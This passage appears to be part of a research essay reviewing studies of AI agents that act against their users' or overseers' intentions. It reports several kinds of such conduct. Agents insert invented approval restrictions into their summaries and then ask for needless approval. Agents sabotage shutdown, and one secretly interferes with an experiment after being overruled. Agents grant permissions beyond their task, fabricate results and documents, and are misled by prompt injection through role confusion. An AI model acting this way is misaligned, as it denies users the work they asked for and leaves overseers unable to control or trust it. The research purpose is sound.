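METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It covers cases in which agents clearly acted against their user's intention, and leaves out tests designed to elicit such behaviour. Of the 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents (21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from OpenAI) and 2 from companies that reported them anonymously. In 25 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody about it. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

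METR scores each incident for how far the agent overreached and how hard it tried to hide this. Neither score reflects whether the agent claimed to have permission, so the totals can't show how common invented orders are. METR picked its own 18 incidents from more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated on a test, which suggests that the agents stood to gain a passing result.

Phone agents are a milder example. When an app asks for access to the contacts or the camera, the phone's owner is meant to decide, but an agent operating the phone can answer instead. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found agents granting permissions that their tasks didn't need. The researchers then told the agents to check whether each permission was strictly necessary and refuse it if not. This often improved the decisions, though not reliably for every model and type of task. An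 agent that taps "allow" to finish the job treats the owner's original request as consent to whatever permissions come up along the way.

Blocked agents also invent results. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models tasks they couldn't complete honestly, such as answering a question about a file when the tool for reading it was broken. In the broken-tool test, Kimi-K2 gave an answer without mentioning the failure 97.5% of the time, and even the most honest model, GPT-4.1, did so 27.5% of the time. When asked to download a document that didn't exist, some models wrote one and presented it as the download.

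These results count against the idea that current agents seek orders. An agent seeking instructions could have easily and honestly gotten one by reporting that the file wouldn't open and asking what to do. Most of the models didn't do this. They behaved as though a task that looked finished was worth more than a new instruction, as you would expect if their training had mainly rewarded finished tasks.

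One group of agents did invent orders, though these were restrictions, not permissions. An agent on a long job may summarize its work so that it can resume later. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that about 5% of such summaries contained a restriction that nobody had imposed, often a requirement to get approval for some action. Most of the invented restrictions that the researchers traced began as a guess in the agent's reasoning, such as "Before publishing, I might need approval." Once the guess was in the summary, the agent could later read it as a rule.

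The original instructions had stated only that some actions needed approval. When the researchers specified that approval was needed only where the rules or the user's request required it, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell to 1.8%, and needless requests for approval fell from 278 to 112. In a larger repeat with new tasks, the agents asked for approval about as often as before when they needed it. Vague wording was enough to make the agents invent restrictions and then seek needless approval, though they gained nothing by it, and clearer wording removed most of this behavior.

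Li and colleagues also found fabrication when training models on financial questions. Some models wrote a question to the user and then wrote the user's answer themselves. This was one of the two main ways questions went wrong, and such failures were about twice as common without the reward for asking at the right time. So rewarding a model for consulting people may sometimes make it less likely to invent what they say, at least when the invented reply isn't rewarded.

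A model may also obey harmful orders and still refuse to forge one. In a simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failing company mislead investors about a payment to himself, and removed the payment from a spreadsheet when he asked. It refused when he next asked it to rewrite the board's minutes to imply that the board had approved the payment. This is a single run, but it suggests that a model can tend to obey without also tending to fabricate approvals.

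### Judging who is speaking by how they sound

Some false orders arise when a language model mistakes the source of a piece of text. The model receives everything as one stream, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning. Markers label the source of each part. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models mostly ignore these labels and infer the source from the text's style.

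To test this, they took ordinary web text and labelled the same passages as coming from each source in turn. They then trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. Next, they applied it to a short conversation about gardening. With correct labels, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With no labels, the figure was 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words, it was 85% again, and the probability that the reasoning came from the user was only 2%.

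The models also confused the source of orders. In three of the models, text written in the style of a user but labelled as tool output registered as the user's with a probability of 79% to 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to plant a false command, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

This would explain how an agent can mistake a sentence in a document, or a guess in its own notes, for an instruction from its operator, even if it isn't seeking instructions. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that identifies the true source of a command from one that has memorised what known attacks look like, and they think current defences rely mostly on memorisation. Training such as *IH-Challenge* made a model much better at rejecting false commands, but if the improvement came from recognising familiar kinds of attack, it might not extend to a false order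 that the model had written itself.

An obedience premium could worsen role confusion if the program that gives out reward makes the same mistake as the model and counts a stray sentence as an order. The model would then earn the premium for following that sentence, and training would strengthen the confusion. If the program keeps an independent record of who gave which order, following a false one earns no premium.

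### Models that refuse to stop

The best-documented failure of current models is the opposite one, disobeying orders. In July 2025, researchers reported giving reasoning models simple maths problems and warning them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed it every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes resisted. One of them, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs, even though it had been told to allow it with the task unfinished.

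Some readers objected that the models had received conflicting instructions, since they couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers tried clearer wording, including a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell but didn't disappear. It increased when they moved the shutdown instruction to the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's message. It also increased when they told the models that they would never run again after the shutdown, which might suggest a wish to survive.

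A commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that the models behave as if a program will always grade their work because they were trained on vast numbers of exercises in which a program rewarded finished tasks. To test this, the commenter rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule. The model would get points for the user's task until it heard that a shutdown was coming, and after that only if the shutdown took place. With this version, telling the models that they would never run again no longer made them noticeably more likely to resist. The commenter had tuned the wording on two of the models, so the results for those two deserve less weight, but the test is better evidence for a drive to finish tasks than for a drive to survive.

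Another critic put the shutdown instruction beside the main goal instead of presenting it as an exception, and saw no resistance in about 15 attempts. That is too few to rule out a 10% rate of resistance, and the set-up was different. In 2026, Biyani and colleagues still found a current model that sometimes failed to stop.

Agents may also override an order for reasons that have little to do with finishing a task. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a research project at an AI company and had objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. After the project's leader told it that the decision was final, it interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but many did so openly. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates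 are weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use.

The theory predicts shutdown resistance in an agent that is rewarded too little for stopping compared with finishing. Such resistance shows that a reward for success can outweigh an explicit order, so designers have a real reason to increase the reward for obedience. It can't show what would happen if they increased it too much. The commenter's scoring rule comes close to testing that, because it offers points for a shutdown only after a warning. A model that took the rule seriously and was stuck on a hard problem would have had a reason to trigger the warning. But the warning came at a fixed point regardless of what the model did.

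### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have trained the same language model with different obedience premiums in a setting where it can affect the orders it gets. Holtman varied the reward for a simulated planner that didn't have to learn its goal, and Hudson trained small networks, but neither experiment involved a model that could talk to its supervisor.

Such an experiment wouldn't need to be large. An agent could do short coding jobs for a simulated supervisor, in a closed environment where nothing it broke would matter. Each finished job would earn 10, and obeying an order to stop would earn a fixed amount that differed between copies of the agent. In one version the agent could affect its orders only by asking questions, in another only by causing faults that the supervisor would notice, and in a third only by writing in the record of orders. If the researchers matched the costs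 and probabilities to those of the delivery robot, the threshold formula would make these predictions:

| Reward for obeying | Needless questions | Deliberate faults | Forged orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | No | No | No |
| 10.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 10.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If each behaviour appeared at about the predicted reward, training would have produced something like the planner in the proof. If the agents asked needless questions equally often at every reward, the questions would be a habit unrelated to the premium. Some real faults would also have to occur, so that the researchers could check whether an agent still reported them honestly.

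A second group of agents should first train with orders that arrive at random, regardless of what the agents do, and only then move to the setting where they can affect orders. This is closer to how developers train models to follow instructions, and it tests the more important claim. Agents in the first group may learn by trial and error to cause orders because doing so is rewarded, but those in the second group would never have been rewarded for causing one. If those with a higher premium still began to cause more orders, then rewarding them for obeying would have given them the goal of receiving orders.

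A negative result could mean only that an agent never tried the behaviour that earns the premium, as may have happened with Hudson's agents that were rewarded for accepting shutdown. The researchers could guard against this by showing some agents an example of each way to bring about an order before training. They could also repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models, since a stronger model may work out how to collect a premium that a weaker one ignores.
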